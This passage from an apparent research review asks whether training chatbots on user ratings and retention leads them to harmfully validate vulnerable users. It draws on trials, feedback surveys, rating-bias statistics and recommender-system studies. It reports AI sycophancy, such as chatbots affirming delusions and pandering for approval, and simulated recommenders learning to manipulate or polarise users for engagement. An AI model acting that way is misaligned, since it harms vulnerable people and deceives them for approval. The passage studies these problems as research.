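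The trial's main score also cannot distinguish a large benefit from an equally large harm. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social interactions and relationships, and the score counted only the distance from neutral. The trial did not measure validation, so it cannot show whether Replika affirmed vulnerable people more, or whether they liked being affirmed.

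Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had used Replika again, while 62 per cent of the word-game players said they had gone back to the games. Evidently, most people who don't particularly want an artificial companion do not get hooked on one in three weeks. Only 14 people had continued with Replika, too few to tell whether vulnerable users returned more often.

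### People who have no one else to ask

For some people, the realistic alternative to an affirming chatbot is having nobody to talk to. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Being cut off from understanding people can make someone vulnerable in the sense used here, though belonging to a sexual or gender minority does not. Several participants wrote that they had no one else to ask, could not afford a therapist or had not yet come out. One transgender participant said that looking for affirming resources was disheartening and sometimes meant encountering transphobia, even within the LGBTQ community. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area expected less bias from a chatbot than from the people nearby.

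Hobbs and colleagues conclude that participants who valued sycophancy often did so because they lacked comparable human support. But much of what these participants describe isn't harmful validation. A chatbot can affirm someone's identity without saying anything false or withholding a needed correction. One participant who mentioned having been suicidal valued the chatbot for suggesting many ways to seek help, as a safe reply should. Positive ratings from such people would reward behavior worth keeping, and if a company removed all affirmation, the people with the fewest alternatives would lose that support.

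The same ratings could still lead to harm through training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warned that a model trained on many valid claims may learn to agree in general. Similarly, a reward model trained on isolated people's justified gratitude for affirmation could learn to score affirmation highly for lonely users, even when a user's belief is dangerous. Vulnerable people's approval would then contribute to the harm even if none of them had approved of a harmful reply.

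Some participants in the survey complained that chatbots pandered to them, and one warned that a chatbot that says only what people want to hear could lead to dangerous situations. LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to have used a chatbot in the situations the survey described, although the estimate is just compatible with no difference. A third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with nearly three-quarters of the other LGBTQ+ participants.

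Reddit users were similarly divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. A rough keyword count classed 9.96 per cent of the discussion as positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46 per cent as negative. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma, with low self-esteem or without supportive friends or family. Some said validating replies had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few said the chatbot had saved their lives.

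One user with health anxiety, by contrast, called ChatGPT's constant agreement terrible for mental health. This user had asked it for data about illnesses, received the figures without being asked why they were needed, and become more anxious. This clear objection to being accommodated fits the underweighting account. The users who were grateful for validation fit active selection better, but only if some of what they welcomed was harming them, which cannot be established from their posts. A company would need to know how many vulnerable users there are of each kind and which of them rate replies.

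### What would show that feedback is the cause

Even clear proof that chatbots treat vulnerable people worse would not show that user feedback was the cause. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that training may reward supportive habits that happen to reinforce symptoms, but they call this one interpretation. They also mention that companies may have focused their safety training on some kinds of user more than others. In Moore and colleagues' logs, several people had asked the chatbot to play a character or write mystical texts. A chatbot that follows instructions well could keep doing this for a long time, even if its training had never rewarded it for pleasing users.

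The differences between models are also hard to explain by user feedback alone. OpenAI has trained on thumbs ratings, yet GPT-5.5 was among the safest models in the tests with deluded users. OLMo-3-7B was among the least safe, though it comes from a research institute, the Allen Institute for AI, rather than a company with a mass-market chatbot. It therefore seems that models can fail this way without live user feedback, and that other training can prevent the failure when such feedback is used. OLMo could still have learned this behavior indirectly, from example answers written by other companies' chatbots.

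The comparison that would settle the matter needs two versions of one chatbot that differ only in whether user feedback influenced their training. Researchers would give both versions matched conversations with vulnerable and other users, and measure how often each reply was harmfully validating:

effect of feedback on the gap = (V₁ − N₁) − (V₀ − N₀)

Suppose a model trained without user feedback has a harmful validation rate of 12 per cent for vulnerable users and 8 per cent for others, while a version trained with feedback has rates of 20 and 10 per cent. Someone who examined only the version trained with feedback would find a gap of 10 points and might attribute all of it to feedback. The gap was already 4 points without feedback, so feedback added 6.

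A third version, trained on feedback from everyone except vulnerable users, could help to separate the two explanations. If the rate of harmful validation for vulnerable users fell from 20 per cent back towards 12, their own approval had been teaching the chatbot to validate them, as active selection predicts. If it stayed near 20, other users' ratings would have been enough to produce it. A company would first have to identify vulnerable users' ratings well enough to leave them out.

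The first comparison is much easier, and companies have already built suitable chatbots. A company with versions like the three that Han and colleagues trained at Meta could run the matched conversations from *Lost in Delusion* on all of them without involving patients. Companies could also use this test when deciding which version to release. For example, OpenAI could compare HH, the version of GPT-4o that users preferred in April 2025, with the candidates it rejected to find out whether HH was also the most willing to accept a delusion.

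## Surveys and audits of who gives feedback

Leaving vulnerable users' ratings out of training can change a chatbot only if those users rate replies. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages by users' self-reported age and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine, but not by whether they rate replies. Outside researchers have had to ask users about their habits or look for reactions in chat logs.

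### The people who rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They advertised on their own social media accounts, on forums for programmers and AI developers, and on a Discord server for ChatGPT users. To reach people outside the field, they also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked candidates whether they had used chatbots and submitted feedback. The sample therefore consists mostly of people who give feedback, so the survey doesn't measure how common they are among all users.

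Of the respondents, 63.1 per cent were men and over three quarters were aged 18 to 34. Before ChatGPT, 41 per cent had made more than casual use of AI or data science tools, and 21 per cent worked or had worked in a related field.

Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to have pressed a thumbs button, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1). The kinds of feedback people gave hardly varied with age or gender. The sample may therefore have included many young men because of where the researchers advertised and who used ChatGPT in its first months, rather than because young men were more eager to give feedback.

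ChatGPT's users have changed a great deal since then. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that early adopters were disproportionately men but that the gap had narrowed dramatically by July 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically masculine first names fell from about 80 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in June 2025. The link between frequent use and rating is more likely to have lasted, because someone who sees more replies has more chances to rate one.

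Research on older kinds of software found a different age pattern. In *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and colleagues surveyed 1,040 people in December 2019 about written feedback in app stores, on product forums and on social media. Men reported writing more feedback than women, and people who spent more hours a day on their devices reported writing more than those who spent fewer. People between 35 and 45 reported writing the most. The researchers recruited largely from a pool of university students, so they had relatively few older respondents. They also cite a study of Apple's app store in which men wrote 57 per cent of reviews overall, but 83 per cent in India and 33 per cent in Australia, so a skew found in one country or product may not hold in another.

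Paid annotators are not representative of the public either. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that earlier research also found that contributors to human feedback datasets were mostly young people and men. But age and gender are poor indicators of whether a sample includes vulnerable people, since it could match the population on both and still contain nobody in a crisis.

In a second survey, Tizard and colleagues asked 936 people why they did not give feedback when software disappointed them. The top three reasons were that they looked for an existing answer, switched to another app, or expected a fix to take too long. Someone who switches chatbots because she finds the flattery unsettling leaves no thumbs-down, and a retention metric would record that she left but not why. Of the 78 people in the ChatGPT survey who had not used any of the feedback features, about a third did not know the features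 existed.

Users who write comments mostly want to improve the product's performance. Among the 152 people in the ChatGPT survey who had written comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. The interface also did not let users change a rating later, so if the woman with the tablets had pressed thumbs-up on the reply that called her brave, she could not have taken it back after her relapse.

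### Which conversations draw a reaction

Some users who press no button react in their next message, by thanking the chatbot or telling it to try again. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a GPT-4 model to detect such reactions in 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The model found reactions in 12.8 per cent of the conversations, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447.

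The researchers conclude that people are more likely to give feedback when they are dissatisfied. The counts alone can't establish this, because they would look the same if users were disappointed more often than pleased. The measured rate of feedback also depends heavily on how feedback is defined. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted any rephrased request or request for a missing detail as negative feedback. They too found that praise was rare.

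Button ratings, by contrast, can be mostly positive. Users gave a thumbs-up in about 80 per cent of Anthropic's rated conversations, and gave the top score to 84 per cent of the replies they rated on Chai. One likely reason is that a typed complaint can get the user a better answer immediately, while a thumbs-down does not. A company that trains on both kinds of feedback may therefore be learning from quite different moments in its users' conversations.

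Shi and colleagues had people examine a sample of the typed reactions, and most of the dissatisfaction concerned factual errors or a need for revision. Users can see these faults, unlike most harmful validation. The researchers' list of nine signs of satisfaction also includes sharing personal details. That may be reasonable for ordinary chats, but it could classify someone who confides in a chatbot out of desperation as satisfied.

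Users sometimes praise replies that a company would not want to encourage. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they inspected the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the model when it did not refuse an inappropriate request. In a second dataset, from Chatbot Arena, some people used praise to coax a model into harmful tasks. These comparisons are rough because the researchers used a language model to find the feedback, and on fully labelled conversations it had found only 36 per cent of the feedback they had marked by hand. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so they can't explain most of the negative feedback.

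A dataset's builders can also remove unusual users on purpose. To make their test set represent the majority, Shi and colleagues sorted users' requests and preferences into 70 groups and kept the ten most typical examples from each. This is sensible for a general benchmark, but if most people who ask about stopping medication want a quick factual answer, the test would leave out the few who need the chatbot to slow down, and a model could score well while failing them.

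### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Missing ratings cause little bias if the people who rate resemble those who don't. If the two groups differ only in ways the company can observe, such as country or frequency of use, it can correct for this by giving more weight to ratings from underrepresented users. Correction is harder when ratings are "missing not at random", meaning that even among users who look the same to the company, the chance that someone rates depends on what the rating would have been.

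Suppose a chatbot validates the user in each of a million conversations, 2 per cent of which involve a user in crisis. Suppose also that most users approve of its replies but most users in crisis don't, and that those who disapprove while in crisis usually close the app without rating anything.

| | Other users | Users in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Users who approve | 80% | 40% |
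| Chance of a rating if they approve | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a rating if they disapprove | 2% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 15,680 | 160 |
| Thumbs-down | 3,920 | 60 |
| Approval according to the ratings | 80% | 73% |

Users in crisis account for 2 per cent of the conversations but only 1.1 per cent of the ratings. If the company could identify them, it could restore their share by counting each of their ratings about 1.8 times. But their approval would still appear to be 73 per cent instead of 40, so the extra weight would strengthen a misleading signal. The underweighting explanation assumes that this group mostly rejects validation, yet its ratings would suggest that it rewards validation. Ratings could also understate approval. If users in crisis rated 2 per cent of the replies they disliked and 0.5 per cent of those they liked, their approval would appear to be 14 per cent.

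A simple formula connects the ratings to the truth. If q is the true share of people who approve, and κ is how many times likelier people are to rate when they disapprove than when they approve, then:

q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

In the table, κ is 0.25 for users in crisis. Their 160 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down give odds of 2.67, and multiplying by κ gives 0.67, which corresponds to true approval of 40 per cent. But a company sees only the ratings, not κ. The same ratings would result if κ were 1, everyone in the group rated 1.1 per cent of the time, and true approval were 73 per cent.

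The same uncertainty affects real figures. Anthropic's 80 per cent approval rate would mean true approval of about 91 per cent if dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and about 66 per cent if they were half as likely. Its finding that users approved more often of conversations that might distort their beliefs could also be partly an artefact, if users who disliked such conversations tended to leave without rating them.

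### A statistical correction and its limits

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate users' true satisfaction from sparse ratings. They report that users of deployed systems rate between 0.5 and 5 per cent of interactions, and they cite one system whose estimated quality was 34 per cent from the raw ratings and 83 per cent after correction.

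Their method first sorts conversations by topic. For each topic, the company knows how many conversations there were, how many were rated, and how many ratings were positive. It wants to know the share of users who were satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users do. The ratings give only two equations for these three unknowns, so many answers fit equally well, as in the example above.

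The researchers therefore assume that satisfied users rate about 7 per cent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a wide margin around both numbers. A Bayesian model combines these assumptions with the counts. The model treats the topics as related, which moves estimates for topics with few ratings towards the overall average.

To test the method, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four replies to each prompt. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as a satisfied user, so the true satisfaction rate was 62.5 per cent. They then hid most of the scores and simulated users who rated more often when dissatisfied, with a different tendency for each topic. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

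| Highest possible value of κ | Error of the raw ratings | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The correction kept the error between about 4 and 13 points, while the error in the raw ratings grew steadily. Without the assumptions about who rates, similar models missed by 22 to 33 points in the test where κ could reach 10. But because of those assumptions, the correction made the estimate worse when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate (first row). In 50 repetitions, the method's 95 per cent range always contained the true value, but the range was typically 40 points wide, too wide to tell which of two similar chatbot versions users prefer.

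The method could easily mislead if applied to vulnerable users. In the invented example, vulnerable users who disapproved were less likely to rate, the reverse of what Morandi and Viswanathan assume. Setting κ to 2.5, when the correct value is 0.25, would raise the estimate of these users' approval from 73 to about 87 per cent, further from the true 40. A company would need to measure κ separately for these users, for instance by asking a random sample of people what they thought of a conversation they had not rated.

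The method also has trouble with rare topics. In the test, the sorting step could not place about half of the prompts in any topic, and the researchers dropped them. Conversations about an unusual delusion might also be dropped. If they did form a small topic, the model would pull its estimate for them towards that of ordinary users. Even a perfect correction would show only whether users approved, not how they fared.

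### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how common signs of serious distress are among ChatGPT users, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
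| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row, so the three groups total at most 0.37 per cent of weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two rows at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

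OpenAI warns that these numbers may change materially as its methods improve. A detector that catches most of the people in a very small group will also produce some false alarms, and even a low rate of false alarms among hundreds of millions of healthy users can make up a large part of the total. But the numbers leave out people who hide their distress, and weekly figures don't show how many people go through a crisis in a year.

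Impressions from public posts can be much less accurate. On his blog forklightning, David Deming, an economist who worked on the study of ChatGPT use, discusses a Harvard Business Review article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based on online forums such as Reddit. He writes that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9 per cent of messages in ChatGPT's own data. People who post about their chatbot evidently differ considerably from those who only use it.

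The groups in the table are too small to affect an average much, but they might still supply enough examples for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues simulated. Deming's figures imply roughly 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in mid-2025, since tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 per cent of messages, or more than 260 million a day. If 0.01 per cent of all messages show signs of psychosis or mania, that is about 250,000 a day. If users rated one in a thousand of the replies to those messages, roughly the rate at which Meta AI's users leave hearts, OpenAI would receive about 250 such ratings a day, or more than 90,000 a year. This assumes that people with these signs rate replies as often as everyone else.

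### Too few ratings or too many

None of the surveys, feedback datasets or usage statistics described here records the mental health of the people who gave the ratings. It is therefore unknown whether vulnerable people rate more or less often than others, and either is plausible.

People in acute distress probably rate fewer replies. Someone who is terrified or planning to harm herself has little reason to help a company improve its product. Someone who thinks the chatbot is spying on her may avoid the rating buttons or opt out of having her chats used for training. Safety systems can also remove some of the remaining evidence. OpenAI now moves sensitive conversations to safer models, so a rating given after the switch would apply to the safer model's reply. The model that handled the earlier part of the conversation might never be rated.

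Loneliness and attachment could easily have the opposite effect, because they give people reasons to use a chatbot more. If the 0.15 per cent of users with signs of heightened attachment sent five times as many messages as other people and were twice as likely to rate each reply, they would supply about 1.5 per cent of all ratings, ten times their share of users. Measures of total use would give them extra weight even if they never rated a reply. People may also express more gratitude in personal conversations than when asking for code, as the pattern of hearts on Meta AI suggests.

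A growing share of Claude's rated conversations show signs of vulnerability. This is consistent with vulnerable users being over-represented in feedback, but confirming it would require the rate in unrated conversations from the same months. It may also be that lonely or attached users are over-represented while people in acute crisis are nearly absent. A reward model trained on such feedback could then score responses to people in acute crisis based on lonely users' gratitude, because its training data would contain very few reactions from people in crisis.

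## Evidence from recommender systems

Researchers know little about how vulnerable people rate chatbots, but they have a longer record of how people respond to recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see on services such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. Most large platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what platforms have learned from this, drawing on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven of them. Some of the experiments ran for years, and no published chatbot trial has run that long.

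### When people do what they would rather not

Engagement is a good guide to what people want only if they do what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host's conclusion would probably have been right.

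Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For someone who chooses to visit:

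expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers items the user wanted to see, and the second covers items she saw only because she couldn't stop. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
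| Much harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |

Two of the changes lengthen the visit to 13 items, but one cuts the user's benefit from 5 to 2 and the other raises it to 6.5. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell them apart. As p rises, engagement climbs steadily, then collapses when p is a little above 0.83, because the user expects to lose by visiting and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement is highest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. The platform in the model is trying to make users happy, and it goes wrong only because it infers their preferences from their behaviour.

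In this model, however, the user's considered self knows what an average visit is worth and stays away if the value is negative, which limits the harm. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot is helping her has no such protection, because she would approve of its replies even on reflection. The model therefore fits compulsive chatbot use better than it fits harmful validation of a belief.

### What Twitter's ranking added

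In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 users and, in February 2023, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Because each person judged both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

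The table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

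Twitter had its own evidence that engagement ranking kept people on the site. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users it assigned to a chronological feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Yet people in the audit barely preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they liked the political tweets that the algorithm selected less than the most recent ones.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but it was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common, and tweets from the other side were rarer.

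Choosing tweets by what people said they wanted removed much of what upset them and kept what agreed with them. This is probably the audit's most relevant result for chatbots, because a thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a click. The problem may be fixable. People often gave several tweets the same score, and when the researchers broke these ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

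The simulated feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had already picked half of them. The audit also measured immediate reactions. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

### Recommenders that gain by changing people

A recommender that plans ahead may be able to raise engagement by changing what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted partly according to what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. A third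 also planned ahead but received extra reward for choices that would have suited the users if it had not shifted their tastes.

The researchers valued the chosen items by the tastes users had at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
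| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with the correction | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Simulated recommenders that planned ahead raised engagement by about 31 per cent, but users would have found the items worthless by their original preferences. The correction reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent compared with uncorrected planning, a large loss for a company that competes for attention. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users would raise engagement, and they note that real settings may differ.

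Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a recommender could also learn which users to make more partisan. It recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. They assumed that articles from the opposing side would make partisan users more partisan. With a left-leaning user, the recommender first tested which articles got clicks. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles to collect clicks. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. It didn't try to change centrist users, because no article it showed could shift their views.

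A much simpler strategy, which showed random articles for a while and then only articles from the most popular source, earned about as many clicks. The recommender still learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A company can't assume that a system will avoid manipulation just because manipulation brings little extra reward. But the simulation was highly abstract, with five users and a built-in way to polarise them, and it gives no estimate of how often real recommenders manipulate users.

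Both studies bear on whether to use ratings or retention. A chatbot rewarded for the rating of each reply gains less from changing a user over several weeks than one rewarded for keeping her as a user. Retention can reflect regret that comes later, but a system that plans ahead could also raise it by making people easier to please. Companies that use retention only to choose between finished versions avoid training a model to plan this way, though they could still pick a version that happens to have the same effect.

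### Satisfaction surveys and quality ratings

Platforms have long ranked content by other signals as well as engagement, and the effects on retention can take months to appear. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several measures of quality from the feed ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

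Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch, and tests that short would probably have favoured the worse feed in both cases. Meta's tests of its chat characters lasted seven days. A flattering chatbot that does well in a short test might fail a longer one, but only if users tire of flattery as they tire of clickbait.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were also using surveys about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the person's time. Platforms show these questions to a random sample, which reduces the bias from a few very active users supplying most of the likes, but few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Kuaishou, a Chinese video service, a satisfaction question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and gets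 a response less than 2 per cent of the time, or fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

Even these weak predictions can improve a feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a person's interests. In a test with more than ten million users, adding it to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and reduced low ones by 6.84 per cent. Engagement rose by 5.2 per cent and retention also improved, so using people's feedback to rank videos does not necessarily make them use a platform less.

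However, the surveys are not fully independent of engagement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day visits better than likes or other survey questions did, and using them in the ranking raised engagement and retention. The researchers had designed the question for that purpose. Kuaishou's team validated its question partly by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. Surveys chosen because they agree with engagement are unlikely to reveal harms that engagement data don't show.

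Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also had trouble getting ratings below 4 on a five-point scale. Similarly, Chai's users gave most replies the top score.

### Average effects and vulnerable groups

None of these surveys measures whether people are better off, and experiments that do measure well-being mostly find no effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, but well-being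 did not change.

These null results are good evidence that such changes have little effect on the average user within a few months, but they can't rule out serious harm to a small group. If a change lowered well-being by half a standard deviation for 2 per cent of users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little for most of these experiments to detect.

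The best evidence on a vulnerable group concerns eating disorders. Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* describes an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers from the 2023–24 school year. Researchers asked the teenagers how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then examined what they had seen over three months. Posts that focused on bodies or disordered eating made up 10.5 per cent of what the 223 most dissatisfied teenagers saw, and 3.3 per cent of what the others saw. Meta's researchers stressed that they couldn't establish whether the posts caused the dissatisfaction, because teenagers who were already unhappy may have looked for such posts.

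*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating what people approved of from what they were shown. It analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. According to Psychology Perspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, those with eating disorders received 335 per cent more dieting videos and 146 per cent more appearance-oriented ones. But *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), reports that they were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, for instance by liking them, and suggests that the algorithm was responding to passive signals such as watch time.

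The two groups also spent the same amount of time on TikTok, although those with eating disorders found it much harder to stop. The *Social Media Community Report* (2026) from NEDA, an American eating disorder organisation, found a similar pattern. Respondents who said social media had triggered their symptoms spent about as long online as the others, but were twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid even when they tried. They were also more than four times as likely to have joined a private dieting or "thinspiration" group, so the feed was not their only source of such material. A company that monitored only hours of use could not have distinguished the affected users in either study from the others.

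This complicates active selection, which assumes that vulnerable people approve of what harms them. On TikTok, their attention may have been enough to keep harmful content in their feeds, even when they gave little sign of approval. One respondent to NEDA's survey had blocked everything that seemed disordered but still saw such content. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform may have kept learning from the respondent's impulsive self even after their considered self had objected.

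It is less clear whether the videos make eating disorders worse over time. In the experiments in the 2026 review, young women felt worse about their bodies soon after watching dieting or pro-anorexia videos. But a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image. The study was too small to detect modest changes within individuals, and it measured use rather than what the girls saw.

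Effects also differ between groups, and some people benefit. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported internal Facebook research in which 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) responded that, among teenage boys with each of the 12 problems surveyed, such as loneliness, anxiety or eating issues, more said Instagram made the problem better than said it made it worse. Both findings come from the company's own research and rely on what teenagers believed had affected them. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* summarises interviews with 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders, who described being steered towards diet content and finding support for recovery on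 the same platforms.

### How far feeds resemble chatbots

The evidence against optimising for engagement applies most directly to chatbots that companies select for conversation length or return visits. It applies less well to thumbs ratings, because people can linger over a reply without approving of it. Replacing behavioural signals with deliberate ratings would probably help people who use a chatbot more than they want to. It would help less when a user's considered judgment is mistaken, and Milli and colleagues' simulated feed suggests that deliberate choices can still favour agreement.

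Feeds also usually respond to feedback faster than chatbots do. Watching one diet video can change what a feed shows the same person next. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people with experience of disordered eating, who reported that such content multiplied after very little engagement. A thumbs-up normally affects a chatbot only after the company retrains it. The rapid escalation that people describe on TikTok is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training chatbots on ratings.

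A recommender feed can show people only what somebody has already made, and a moderator who removes a harmful video removes it for everyone. A chatbot can write a new endorsement, unseen by any moderator, of one person's plan to stop her medication. But she has told the chatbot about her plan, whereas in a feed her situation has to be inferred from what she watches. The chatbot therefore has a better chance to respond safely, though weaker models often failed to do so in the tests with deluded users.

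Methods for finding harm in recommender systems transfer to chatbots more easily than estimates of its size. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user. A chatbot company could set a similar target without diagnosing anyone. Suppose that 1 per cent of all replies are harmfully validating, but 5 per cent of users receive all of them. If every user receives the same number of replies, 20 per cent of the replies to that group are harmful, but a release test that reports only the average would show 1 per cent.

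## What happens when the feedback signal is changed

If training on user approval causes harmful validation, training on a different signal should reduce it. Three changes keep users' immediate approval as the main signal: the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived, vetoes on harmful training examples, and corrections for who gives ratings. Other trials replace that signal by collecting ratings after the consequences appear, giving priority to the group that the model serves worst, or using clinicians' judgment.

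A better signal could also correct a fault that came from somewhere else in training, so the most informative trials change only the signal.

### Ratings after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran a trial of this kind. They start from the observation that a user who rates advice at the end of a conversation is rating the outcome she expects, and the chatbot has just influenced her expectations. If U(s) is how well things turn out for her when the world is in state s, then roughly:

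immediate rating = average of U(s), with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the chat

hindsight rating = average of U(s), with s drawn from a simulator that ignores what the chatbot claimed

A chatbot can raise the user's immediate rating by making her too optimistic, but her hindsight rating goes up only if it helps her decide well. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot's claims don't affect them, so exaggerating doesn't raise the hindsight rating.

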